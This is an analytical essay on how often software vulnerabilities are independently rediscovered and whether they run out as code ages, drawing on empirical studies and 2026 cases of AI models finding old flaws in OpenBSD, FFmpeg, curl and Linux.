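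Rescorla and Simon both believed a flaw could last a long time without being hard to find. Rescorla thought obvious flaws survive because few people look closely, and Simon thought a flaw can go unnoticed until the people who might find it learn of the relevant idea. They disagreed about how soon a second person would find the flaw after the first. If Rescorla is right, the second finder may take as long as the first did, whereas Simon would expect the second discovery soon. Rick Wash (2004) noted that Simon's view weakens the case for looking for a flaw first, if attackers are about to find it anyway and defenders then learn of it from the attacks. He asked for evidence beyond anecdotes.

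### Microsoft's double credits

Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit more than one person with reporting a flaw. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, examined the bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and used the finders' published reports and emails to check that they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had more than one independent finder; 12 had two and 2 had three.

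The count includes only second finders who reported a flaw before Microsoft released the patch, usually within three months of the first report. Microsoft also may not have recorded every second report. Ozment therefore thinks 7.7% is more likely too low than too high. Some pairs of reports came close together, in one case nine days apart. For another flaw, the first report arrived around April 2002 and the second in August 2004, two months before the patch.

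A rough calculation suggests that these matches were more than chance. Outside finders sent Microsoft about 65 credited reports a year, or 16 in three months. If each report were a random draw from one pool of flaws, a 7.7% chance of a match within three months would imply a pool of only about 200 flaws across all of Microsoft's products. Microsoft was announcing 96 flaws a year, so it would have emptied that pool in about two years unless new flaws kept entering it. The pool could be larger if patches took longer on average, but it seems more likely that finders were concentrating on some of the flaws.

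Ozment suggests several reasons why separate searchers might find the same vulnerability. They use similar tools, and the security-critical part of a product may be small. When someone describes a new type of flaw, others look for more examples. Searchers also follow fashions in targets. Between August and October 2004, for example, they published 22 flaws in software libraries that process images. This resembles Simon's waves of interest, but Ozment's overall judgement is also partly compatible with Rescorla's view, because he describes discovery as fundamentally random, with some non-random influences.

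### A private stockpile

Intelligence agencies, unlike people who report flaws to Microsoft, may want to keep a flaw secret and use it. The risk depends on how soon someone else will find it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on 207 zero-days, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private research group whose collection they consider fairly typical of what a sophisticated government might hold. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown at the end of that period.

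In the median year, other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the vulnerabilities in the stockpile. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. A vulnerability and its exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the vulnerability. A constant chance of discovery would have to be about 13% a year to produce that average, so the 5.76% should not be read as a fixed yearly risk. The rate varied greatly from year to year, and others found vulnerabilities faster after 2008 than before.

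A quarter of the flaws lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Luck could account for most of this spread, so the long-lived flaws were not necessarily harder to find. If every flaw had the same constant chance of discovery and the average life was 6.9 years, a quarter would be found within 2.0 years and a quarter would last more than 9.6, which is fairly close to the actual spread.

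Ablon and Bogart also looked for traits that might predict how long a flaw would last. They compared types of flaw, computing platforms, open and closed source code, and kinds of attack, and found no statistically significant differences. The time needed to write the attack code didn't appear to matter either. With so few rediscovered flaws in the data, the test could have missed real differences. However, flaws that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Perhaps the sellers had also offered them to other buyers, or had looked in places where many other people were looking.

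Ablon and Bogart say that low overlap may mean that flaws are dense, very hard to find, or both, and they don't conclude that the flaws in the stockpile are hard to find. The group may also have searched differently from the people who report flaws publicly, and fuzzing and reading code by hand often reveal different flaws.

### Three counts for Chrome

*Taking Stock*, a Harvard study published in July 2017 (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), arrived at higher rates. It covered more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that separate parties find 15% to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year. For Google's browser Chrome, it put the rate at 12.57% within 60 days. When Herr and Ablon presented their studies together at the Black Hat security conference that year, their slides gave an overall rate of 6.2% for Chrome. In October, Herr and colleagues published a revised paper that put it at 10.8%.

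Herr and colleagues had originally relied on labels in Chrome's bug database, where "duplicate" didn't always mean that two parties had found the same flaw. Sometimes one person had reported it twice, or Google's automated fuzzing system, ClusterFuzz, had found it repeatedly. For the revision, they checked the duplicates by hand and kept only those from different parties, including flaws found by both ClusterFuzz and an outsider. They counted 108 duplicates among 1,739 flaws in the slides (6.2%) and 195 among 1,798 in the revised paper (10.8%). The number of flaws hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference in rates comes from which duplicates they counted.

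The revised data cover 2,679 flaws, almost all of high or critical severity, and 12.7% had at least one duplicate. The rate was 21.9% for Google's Android operating system, 14.0% for the browser Firefox and 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws. Two teams found Heartbleed, the most famous duplicate, within days of each other in 2014, but it isn't counted because OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

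Other gaps in the records also lower the rates. Once a patch is public, hardly anyone reports the flaw again, and some open-source projects may release a patch within a week. Less severe flaws may have more duplicates. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down. But some people raise the rates by reporting a flaw under several names to collect extra rewards. Also, when a well-known researcher publishes a flaw in a component, others start searching that component, so their discoveries are not fully independent.

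More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within about a month of the first report. This timing is consistent with Simon's waves of interest, but patches would produce the same pattern because they cut off later reports.

The flaws with several duplicates are more informative about difficulty. About 20% of the Chrome flaws with a duplicate had more than one, as did about 30% of those in Firefox and Android. If every flaw had been equally easy to find again and had stayed open to reports for the same time, Chrome's duplicate rate of 10.8% would imply that only about 6% of its duplicated flaws had more than one duplicate, and the figure for Android would be 12%. Duplicate reports therefore seem to have been concentrated on certain flaws. Some of these flaws may have waited longer for a patch, but Herr and colleagues also suggest that flaws with duplicates are comparatively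 shallow.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Flaws | Who had to find the flaw again | Time allowed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Another person reporting to Microsoft | Until the patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 in a private stockpile | Anyone who made it public | One year | 5.76% |
| Herr and colleagues, revised | 2,679 in four open-source projects | Any other party reporting it | Until the patch | 12.7% |

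Herr and colleagues reject the RAND finding that others find less than 1% of flaws within 90 days. Their own three-month figures were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. They point out that nobody can check the RAND data, which are secret, and that only about 127 of the 207 flaws had accurate dates. But they also accept that the two studies addressed different questions. Theirs covers any two parties who report the same flaw to its maker, while the RAND study compares one group's secret collection of flaws, chosen for use in operations, with what everyone else makes public.

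A more important limitation for the inference is that all three studies include only flaws that someone found, and searchers find easy flaws more often. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each of which a searcher finds with probability 0.5, and 900 difficult ones, each with probability 0.01. The first searcher finds about 50 easy flaws and 9 difficult ones. A second searcher finds about 25 of those 59, a rediscovery rate of 42%, although a searcher's average chance of finding a flaw in this program is only 5.9%. After both searches, about 907 flaws remain, and 882 of them are difficult. A high rediscovery rate among known flaws is thus compatible with most surviving flaws being hard to find.

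### Duplicate reports to the Linux kernel

In 2026, the Linux kernel's security list began to receive duplicate reports every day, with two different people reporting the same bug. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that this never used to happen. About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. Over the following year the number rose to perhaps ten a week, and worthless AI-generated reports made up the increase. Since the start of 2026 the list has received five to ten a day, most of them correct.

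Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team had seen several independent groups that use language models report the same flaw during an *embargo*, the period in which finders and maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied to him in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, Torvalds blamed the duplicates on people running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware in *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports...*. Maintainers were spending their time directing reporters to fixes they had merged weeks earlier.

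A company called ROI AI disputed this. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that most maintainers have probably stopped answering invalid AI-generated reports, so their silence is weak evidence. A dozen reports are also too few to settle the matter, because even if one report in ten were a duplicate, a batch of twelve would contain none 28% of the time.

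Few measured rates are available. PentesterLab (2026) describes an AI bug-hunter that reportedly found 126 vulnerabilities, 35 of which (28%) were duplicates. That is close to the rate Bugcrowd reported for its second severity level in 2017, before people had such tools. The two sources may count duplicates differently, but their figures don't clearly show that AI has raised the rate in bug-bounty programmes.

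OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) reports that a single run of an automated system found 948 Linux kernel flaws that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. According to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (2026), a third of these flaws were being publicly discussed. If that discussion came before OpenAI's reports, the overlap with other searchers was large, but some of the discussion may have been a response to those reports.

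Some apparent rediscoveries are not independent. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (Kaufman, 2026) describes how Hyunwoo Kim publicly posted a fix for a Linux flaw but told only a closed list of engineers why it mattered. Someone else noticed the fix, worked out why it mattered and made that public. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, a finder named Trevor, who had not used AI, explains that "anyone can read code commits".

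### More effort, similar tools or easier flaws

More searching would produce more duplicates even if the flaws stayed the same and the searchers were just as varied. Suppose the kernel had 2,000 flaws, all equally likely to be found, and a report counted as a duplicate if it matched one from the previous week. At two or three reports a week, there would be about one duplicate every six years. At 50 reports a week, there would be more than one duplicate a week, because twenty times as many reports make four hundred times as many pairs that could match.

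Other figures show how much searching has increased. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Linux kernel releases used to fix about 500 flaws with CVE identifiers on average, while version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. Kroah-Hartman hinted that tools had become a little better at finding bugs. The OpenAI run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, so anyone with a modest budget can now find a few.

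Still, volume alone probably doesn't explain daily duplicates. In the same simple model, one match a day at 50 reports a week would require a pool of only about 360 flaws, but OpenAI's run later found 948 of a single type. People also report flaws that maintainers fixed weeks earlier, which allows more time for matches and narrows the gap between those numbers. Even so, reports seem to cluster on some of the flaws, as they did at Microsoft twenty years earlier.

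Similar tools could cause that concentration. In the experiment with 24 configurations, different set-ups found different flaws. If hundreds of people run the same popular model with similar instructions, they lose that variety and keep finding the same flaws. Tarreau says that people who report the same bug use "possibly slightly" different tools. A flaw that several people report in one week may therefore be easy to find with that model but still hard to find without it.

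Duplicates may also occur because the flaws are easy to find. Bachmeyer suggests that a duplicate may mark a flaw as "low-hanging fruit", which people could find with many tools. To separate this from the effect of similar tools, maintainers would need to know which tool each reporter used. If the duplicates came mostly from people using the same model, similar tools would be the better explanation. Duplicates that came just as often from people using different models or working by hand would suggest that the flaws were easy to find.

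It would also help to know how old the duplicated flaws are. Developers keep adding code to the kernel, so two people may report the same flaw because it entered the code a month ago and has had little scrutiny. But if many of the duplicated flaws were ten or twenty years old, their long survival would have been a poor guide to how hard they are for today's searchers to find.

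## Whether vulnerabilities run out as software ages

If searching removes the easy flaws first, people should find fewer and fewer flaws in unchanged code. *Depletion* is a fall in the number of vulnerabilities left to find as developers fix the known ones. Researchers usually look for it by counting the flaws reported in old code over the years, but these counts can mislead in several ways.

### What a count of reports can show

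Suppose a program has 1,000 equally easy flaws, and auditors find a fifth of the remaining ones each year. They find 200 in the first year, 160 in the second and 128 in the third. The number falls only because fewer flaws are left, and each remaining flaw is as easy to find as before. A slowdown in discoveries therefore does not by itself show that the remaining flaws are hard to find.

If some flaws are harder to find than others, the number found each year can fall quickly at first and then level off. Suppose auditors have a 50% chance each year of finding each of 500 easy flaws, and a 1% chance of finding each of 5,000 difficult ones. They find 300 flaws in the first year, about 175 in the second, 80 in the fourth and 46 in the tenth. By then they have found almost all the easy flaws, but about 90% of the difficult ones remain, so the yearly total falls only slowly.

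Both examples assume the same effort every year. If half the auditors leave, reports fall by about half even if nearly all the flaws remain. Rising effort can also hide depletion. In the program with 1,000 equally easy flaws, auditors could keep finding 200 a year for four years, removing 80% of the flaws, if they put in about three times as much effort in the fourth year as in the first. The number of reports would also stay the same if the program had a million flaws and the effort never changed.

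### Rescorla's test

Rescorla's 2004 case against hunting for flaws relied on data from ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities that NIST ran. He studied programs with at least 20 listed flaws. ICAT didn't record when a flaw entered the code, so he used the release date of the earliest affected version. This gave him dates for 1,391 flaws.

He followed four products from their release: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he fitted a straight line to the number of vulnerability reports per quarter, none of the products showed a statistically significant trend. The Windows counts were too irregular to fit an exponential curve. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline in reports only for flaws from 1999.

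When he pooled all the flaws, reports did fall with age, and he estimated the half-life of a flaw at about 2.5 years (3.5 in another part of the paper). But the pooled data exaggerate the decline because they only cover reports from 1997 to 2002, so a program released in 2000 could not contribute any five-year-old flaws.

Rescorla concluded only that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, not that the rate was constant. For Solaris, his best-fitting line falls by roughly 40% over about seven years, from nearly five reports a quarter to fewer than three, but this decline was too small for his test to distinguish from no decline. He also could not correct for how hard people searched, because his only measure of effort was the number of flaws they found. If there was no overall depletion, he thought the most likely explanation was a mixture of some flaws obvious enough for several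 people to find and a large remainder that searching had hardly reduced.

### Old flaws in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) ran a similar test on OpenBSD, whose developers had long given priority to security. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They read old copies of the source code to find out when each flaw had entered it. Their study began with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and covered seven and a half years.

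Of the 140 flaws reported in that time, 87 had been in the code from the start. The developers had audited the system extensively before version 2.2, so many of the 87 had probably survived an audit. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Their median lifetime, counted from the release of version 2.3, was still at least 2.6 years. This is a minimum because it leaves out any flaws still undiscovered when the study ended.

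Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports don't include how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. The decline in reports might therefore mean that people had lost interest. A partial check is possible using their counts for each version, which was current for about six months.

| Flaws reported | While the first seven versions were current | While the last seven versions were current |
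|---|---|---|
| Present from the start | 55 | 29 |
| In newer code | 18 | 31 |
| Total | 73 | 60 |

Reports of flaws in OpenBSD's newer code rose while those in the old code declined, and the total fell by less than a fifth. If people had lost interest in OpenBSD, reports in the newer code should have fallen too, which makes depletion a more likely explanation for the decline in the old code. However, the newer code was growing, and searchers may have moved to it because it included new security software, which attracts attention.

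The shape of the decline also suggests that the easier flaws went first. Ozment and Schechter tried seven standard reliability models, and only Musa's logarithmic model both fitted the data and predicted well. In that model, the rate of discovery falls quickly at first and then more slowly, much like the k/t pattern in large programs. An exponential decline, which would mean that all flaws were equally easy to find, did not fit. But a gradual loss of interest in the old code could produce a similar curve.

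By the model's estimate, people had found 67.6% of the old flaws when the study ended, which would leave about 42. At best, that estimate covers only flaws that people searching at the time could find. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic's AI model found in 2026 was in the code for most of the study, and nobody reported it during that time.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found a similar decline in vulnerability in both, although recent developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

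Studies of whether vulnerabilities run out still have difficulty accounting for effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in the Mozilla and Tomcat projects, the number of people contributing vulnerability fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. More people working on security may have led to more fixes, or more reports may have given more people something to fix.

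### The quiet period after a release

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. In 431 of the releases (62%), the wait for the first published flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. The median wait for the first was 110 days. If flaws were found at random at a constant rate, the first wait would be the longer one only half of the time. With constant effort, depletion would make it the longer one even less often, because discoveries would be fastest just after a release, when all the flaws are still there.

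Clark and colleagues call this the honeymoon effect and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with new software. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found also affected an earlier version. The quiet period before the first flaw, divided by the wait for the next one, was about half as large for these inherited flaws as for new ones, as one would expect if attackers already knew the older code.

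They also argue that the inherited flaws can't have been easy to find, because someone would presumably have found an easy flaw in the version where it first appeared. Their own explanation weakens this inference from survival to difficulty. If people need months to learn a program, a flaw that is easy to find for anyone who knows the code can survive one version because few searchers know it yet.

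The evidence for the effect is also weaker than it looks from the 62% figure. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the new version came out. When Clark and colleagues account for these, the median wait falls to 83 days, and the first wait is typically no longer than the second. They also suggest that the first published flaw may attract other searchers, which would shorten the second wait even if nobody had become more familiar with the program.

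### How long flaws last

The number of people searching for flaws affects how many are reported more than it affects how old the flaws are when developers fix them. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) used records of code changes to estimate this age for 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. Flaws lasted about four years on average. The average was about two years in Chromium, the project on which Chrome is based, and about seven in OpenSSL.

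Within each project, the lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if every flaw had the same chance of discovery each year, whatever its age. A ten-year-old flaw would then be as likely to be found in the next year as one added last month. By chance alone, 24% of flaws would last more than ten years if the average lifetime were seven years, and fewer than 1% would if it were two.

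On this evidence, the age of a known flaw is a poor guide to how hard it was to find. But lifetimes can be measured only for flaws that have been found, and the hardest flaws are the most likely to remain undiscovered. A project could therefore contain many very difficult flaws even if the lifetimes of its known flaws looked exponential.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average age of the flaws developers fixed rose over the years, as did the overall age of the code. If searchers were running out of flaws to find in old code, recent flaws should make up a growing share of what they find, and the average age of the flaws should rise more slowly than that of the code. This happened in some projects, where the vulnerable code was younger than the rest and the gap widened over time. Alexopoulos and colleagues regard this as a possible sign of maturity. The introduction of fuzzers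 did not significantly reduce how long memory-related flaws stayed in the code.

### The surge in 2026

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) covers 304,028 CVE records published between 2018 and the end of October 2026. Organisations published 89,749 records in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. They published 16,949 in October, nearly four times as many as in January.

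Many of the newly reported flaws were old. From July to October 2026, severe flaws at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, depending on the group of software. Most of that increase followed the overall rise in records, and the share of old flaws among records with a known age grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The age is known for most flaws in the Linux kernel but for only 2% to 3% of flaws in the other software.

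These records show that the lower number of reports before 2026 did not mean old code was almost free of severe flaws. They are weaker evidence of how hard those flaws were to find. Among records that name a finder, 70% of the credits in 2026 went to finders with no earlier credit since 2018. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. If finding the flaws had taken rare skill, established researchers should have received more of the credit. Either many of the flaws were easy to find all along, or new tools had made them easy to find. But the 70% covers flaws of all ages, so newcomers may have found a smaller share of the old ones.

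The records measure effort only crudely. The number of distinct finders rose 2.6-fold, while the number of records naming a finder rose 2.1-fold, so records per finder fell by about a fifth. This suggests that the increase came from more people searching rather than from each person finding more. But the records leave out people who searched and found nothing, and they may count a company that runs thousands of AI agents as one finder.

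It is also unclear how much of the surge is due to AI. Between 2.4% and 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder, but most records don't mention any tool, so the true share could be much higher. The number of records also depends partly on which flaws organisations choose to publish, and six organisations account for two thirds of the increase. The share of flaws rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, so a decision to publish more minor flaws can't explain the whole increase. That share also rose when Lbath and colleagues compared only the same organisations and types of flaw.

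Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that flaws are running out in the code whose age they could determine. But without a measure of search effort, it is hard to know how soon such a sign would appear. Suppose searchers find 15,000 old flaws a month. After six months, they would have found 45% of a pool of 200,000 flaws, but less than 5% of a pool of two million. If their effort grew fast enough, the monthly count could keep rising in both cases.

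A better test would hold effort constant. Researchers could run a model on a piece of software, fix the flaws it finds, and run the same model again with the same budget, making no other changes to the code. Ozment and Schechter also discuss a market for newly found flaws. Schechter had argued that prices in such a market would approximate the labour cost of finding a flaw. If prices for flaws in the same code rose while tools and wages stayed the same, that would be evidence that the remaining flaws were getting scarcer or harder to find.

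### Will searchers sweep old code clean?

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once people have searched all the existing code. Lbath and colleagues attribute this view to Heather Adkins of Google and to Jonathan Corbet's report for the news site LWN on the 2026 maintainers' summit. They also cite Jason Clinton of Anthropic as expecting the surge to end. These forecasts assume that flaws are sparse rather than plentiful, in the security writer Bruce Schneier's terms.

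For the opposing view, Lbath and colleagues cite Alex Gaynor, a programmer, and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl. Both argue that developers would never run out of bugs by fixing them one by one. If flaws are plentiful, fixing even thousands of them would barely reduce the number left.

New methods could also keep vulnerabilities from running out. Each wave of interest that Simon described in 2004 might use up the flaws its technique can find and leave the rest for a later wave. Rescorla considered a similar possibility, that discovering a new type of flaw leads to a burst of reports that soon ends. He found little sign of this in the ICAT vulnerability database, where the mix of flaw types stayed fairly constant from 2001 to 2003.

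Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario, based partly on what happened after people began to use fuzzing and code audits, in which the number of records that credit AI peaks and then halves every 10 to 24 months. Such a decline might only mean that current models have found most of what they can find. Researchers could check by running a newer model on old code in which current models no longer find anything. If it found many more flaws, the current models' failure to find them would have reflected the limits of those models more than a shortage of flaws.

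Old code also stays vulnerable until someone fixes the flaws that searchers find. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that search programmes reported to them in bulk. In one such programme, Anthropic sent 3,216 reports directly to projects, and the maintainers had fixed 165 of the flaws by November 2026.

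## Long-standing flaws and open problems that were finally solved

Counts of old vulnerabilities don't show how much work people had put into finding any one of them, but individual cases sometimes do. Once somebody finds an old flaw or solves an old problem, we can ask how much relevant effort had already failed and how the successful attempt differed.

### Three old flaws found by an AI model

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in old, widely used software. They gave the model a program's source code and a prompt that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability". The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check.

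The oldest flaw, in OpenBSD, dates from 1998, when the developers added a feature that lets a computer report exactly which parts of a transmission have arrived. One mistake in the new code was a missing check, which was usually harmless. Another could crash the machine, but only if a single number was both below one value and above a larger one. A number could meet both conditions, though they seem contradictory, because the check was missing and the computer's arithmetic wraps around at very large values. Someone who noticed only one of the mistakes would have had good reason to move on, so this flaw was probably hard to recognise.

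The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

Each run focused on a different file, so most of the thousand runs probably never covered the relevant code. If ten runs did and one of them found the flaw, the detection rate was 10% per relevant run, compared with 0.1% across all runs. Most of the $20,000 therefore went to locating the flaw, and the total is a poor measure of how hard the flaw was to recognise.

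The 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was more serious. It let anyone who could reach the system's file-sharing service over a network take full control of the machine without logging in. Yet it was a common kind of mistake. According to FreeBSD's security advisory, the code copied part of an incoming message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. Programmers have known about such mistakes since at least the 1980s, and even small AI models recognised this one when researchers showed them the relevant code. A lack of careful readers explains the flaw's long survival better than subtlety does.

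### Running a line of code without testing it

The third flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use to read and write video files. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that some have written papers about fuzzing it. By Anthropic's count, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw, which had been there for 16 years.

Running a line of code shows only that it works for the values it received. Suppose an app splits a restaurant bill by dividing the total by the number of diners. Testers could run that line five million times with between one and twenty diners and never see it fail, but a single test with zero diners would crash the app.

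The FFmpeg flaw was similar. The software numbers the pieces of each video frame and reserves one very high number to mean "no piece". Ordinary video has only a handful of pieces per frame, so no piece is ever given the reserved number. That happens only in a frame with tens of thousands of pieces, which a fuzzer that alters files at random is very unlikely to make. The effort E in the formula exp(−rE) should therefore count only the tests that came near the condition that causes the failure, not all five million. If none did, E was close to zero.

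People reading the code could have noticed the clash without making such a file. Carlini and colleagues say that every human reviewer missed it, but nobody knows how many reviewers read that code closely. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code, so reviewers before then had no vulnerability to find. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The model's several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found other vulnerabilities.

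### Few findings in curl, then many

The same model found much less in curl, a data-transfer tool and library. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described the results in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Developers had fuzzed curl for years and paid for several audits. In the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities.

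In early May 2026, Stenberg received a Mythos report that covered 178,000 lines of code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Three others described already documented behaviour, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty non-security bugs.

Stenberg thought it natural that the earlier tools had found more, because they had "many more and easier bugs to find". He also saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than those tools. Either could explain the short list, and one scan isn't enough to tell which does. The report called it unlikely that anyone would find flaws in curl's most heavily used code, and it listed none there. If that expectation led the model to search that code less thoroughly, the result is weak evidence about what flaws were left.

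More flaws soon turned up. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the maintainers had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for the next release by the end of May, and reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that the June release fixed 18, more than any earlier release.

One of the 18 flaws had been in curl since March 2001. If a program using the library changed the certificate or key that identified it to a server, curl might still reuse a connection it had opened with the old one. This doesn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer would miss it. Finding the flaw requires someone to ask whether curl should be reusing the connection.

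Aisle, the security company that found that flaw, said that curl's easy bugs "are long gone" and that the remaining ones are difficult to find. But it lists "code paths that are easily forgotten about" among the places where the remaining flaws lie, and flaws there may have survived only because nobody looked.

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote publicly that Mythos "can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security had an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, writes that Aisle then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. Within days, curl's maintainers had accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Greg Kroah-Hartman said he was seeing the same thing in Linux.

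Fort works for Aisle, which sells the system, but the maintainers decided which reports were valid, and Stenberg had published the other tools' results beforehand. Still, the comparison was not between equal efforts. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn, Stenberg says that several Aisle engineers had spent a lot of time on curl over the previous year or so. Aisle's system may have been better, or its engineers may have learned where to look.

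Three weeks later, an Anthropic researcher used the company's new OSS Scanner service to find a much worse flaw in curl. In rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Stenberg (2026) notes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021. According to Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026), the flaw affected versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, so it was in the code when Mythos scanned curl in May. The May report listed the affected part, which handles the HTTP/2 protocol, among the areas it covered.

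So Anthropic's tools missed a serious flaw in May and found it in September. Stenberg doesn't know which model the scanner uses, so the difference could come from a better model, more runs or different instructions. The flaw was only about a year and a half old, so the decades of testing before that could not have found it.

The scanner's next report, in November, listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted in May. By November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in the project's entire history up to early May, including those from the first months of 2026.

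The later results suggest that curl still had plenty of flaws after the May scan, each in a spot that few people had reason to check. The May scan alone might have suggested that curl was nearly free of flaws and that any left were exceptionally hard to find. Stenberg says that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into, often by combining options in ways that nobody would in practice. He calls the number of such combinations almost infinite. A flaw that appears in only one of them can survive extensive testing even if it is obvious to anyone who tries that combination.

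### A broken encryption scheme

Knowledge from another field can also expose a flaw that earlier scrutiny missed. SIKE was an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the method behind it in 2011, and cryptographers studied it for more than a decade. In early July 2022, NIST chose SIKE for further study in its competition for new encryption standards. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a secret key from the smallest standard version in about an hour on a single processor core.

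SIKE's security depended on a secret map between two elliptic curves. There is still no known practical method for finding such a map from the curves alone. But SIKE also had to reveal where the map sent certain points, because the two parties needed that information to agree on a key. Castryck and Decru combined this information with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The theorem let them test guesses about a small part of the secret, so they could work out the whole secret piece by piece.

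Much of the earlier effort had gone into the general problem of finding a map between two curves, and it did little to test the weakness that broke SIKE. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that the extra points made some variants of the scheme insecure, but the link to Kani's theorem was still missing. That theorem concerns more complicated geometric objects that few cryptographers worked with. Jao said afterwards that the attack required no new mathematics and that someone could have noticed it at any time.

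People who didn't know Kani's theorem might have studied the scheme for another ten years without finding the attack. Someone who knew both the theorem and the scheme might have found it fairly quickly, but few people knew both, and connecting them was part of the difficulty.

### Tests made of unsolved questions

AI researchers have begun to use unsolved questions as tests. A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has found, and a correct answer is useful in itself, but there is no answer key to check it against.

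*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Automatic rules selected older questions that had attracted views and votes but no answers. Language models and then human reviewers removed those that seemed too easy or unclear. When a model attempted the questions, other language models checked its answers for errors, and people then examined the answers that passed. The best model passed the automatic checks on 15% of the questions, and people confirmed that some of those answers were correct.

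The rules about views and votes help by excluding questions that nobody saw, but views are only loosely related to how much effort came from people who could have solved the problem. A question about an obscure medieval dialect could have 5,000 views and none from anyone who reads the dialect. Or an expert might have seen the question and known the answer, but been too busy to write it down.

### Erdős problems listed as open

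The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems in papers and other sources. In 2023, Thomas Bloom started a website that lists them and records which ones are solved. "Open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, so people may not have tried hard to solve a problem listed as open.

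In October 2025, the Erdős problems website listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the website had not marked as solved. They also say that mathematicians have wasted a fair amount of effort on Erdős problems that others had already solved.

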